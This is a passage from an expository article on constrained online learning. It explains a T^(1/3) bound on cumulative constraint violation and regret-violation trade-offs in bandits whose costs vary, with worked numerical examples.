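In two dimensions, a cut can leave the learner far outside the region without shrinking the region's perimeter much. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, therefore track the area as well. Let p be the learner's distance from the region after the cut, and let w be the region's width along the cut. The area falls by at least pw/2, so wide cuts remove more area. The perimeter falls by close to p if w is small, and by at least p²/(2w) if w is larger than p. For wide cuts, multiplying the two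 lower bounds cancels w and leaves p³/4. Because the region starts with a limited area and perimeter, the sum of the distances over T rounds can't exceed order T^(1/3).

With the same scaling as before, their bound on cumulative violation is 4·T^(1/3), or about 86 over 10,000 rounds and 400 over a million. Regret stays at order √T. Balasundaram and colleagues say researchers had widely believed this combination was impossible in two or more dimensions. They conjecture that the violation is at most a constant in two dimensions.

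### Costs that change only a little

Real costs usually change over time, but they are rarely as unpredictable as in the wireless game. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* returns to the strong comparator, which only has to be safe on average, and gives guarantees that weaken as the costs vary more. It measures this variation by C, the total distance over all rounds between the actual mean costs and the set of fixed costs that fits them best.

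If an action's mean cost is 0.4 higher than usual in 100 of 10,000 rounds, and everything else stays the same, C is 40. In the wireless game with equal numbers of quiet and crowded rounds, C is half the number of rounds.

If the learner sees the costs and utilities of all actions after each round, both its regret and its cumulative violation are of order √T + C, up to logarithms. With C = 40, each bound is about 140 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In the wireless game, both bounds are linear, as the impossibility result requires. Some strategy must be strictly safe in every round, but the learner doesn't need to know which one, and it doesn't need to know C in advance.

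For adversarial costs, earlier algorithms that also handle random costs guarantee sublinear regret against a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the comparator's utility. Here ρ is the margin by which some strategy stays below the threshold in every round. If no cost exceeds the threshold by more than 1, a mixture that gives the comparator a weight of ρ/(1 + ρ) and that strategy the rest is safe in every round. For ρ = 0.1, the fraction is 1/11, and the guarantee is no better when the costs change only slightly.

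Changing costs do more damage when the learner sees only the cost of the action it plays. The algorithm for this case starts by playing all actions equally often for about T^β rounds, where β is again a parameter. An adversary that concentrates its changes in these rounds can distort the estimated costs by order C/T^β, which adds up to order C·T^(1−β) over T rounds. The regret bound is of order T^β + C·T^(1−β). For β of at least 1/2, the violation bound is of order T^β + C.

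With C = 40 and 10,000 rounds, β = 1/2 gives a regret of about 4,100 and a violation of about 140. Raising β to 3/4 reduces the regret to about 1,400 but increases the violation to about 1,040. A longer initial phase makes the estimates harder to distort, but the learner plays unsafe actions more often. The learner also has to choose the length of this phase before it knows how much the costs will change.
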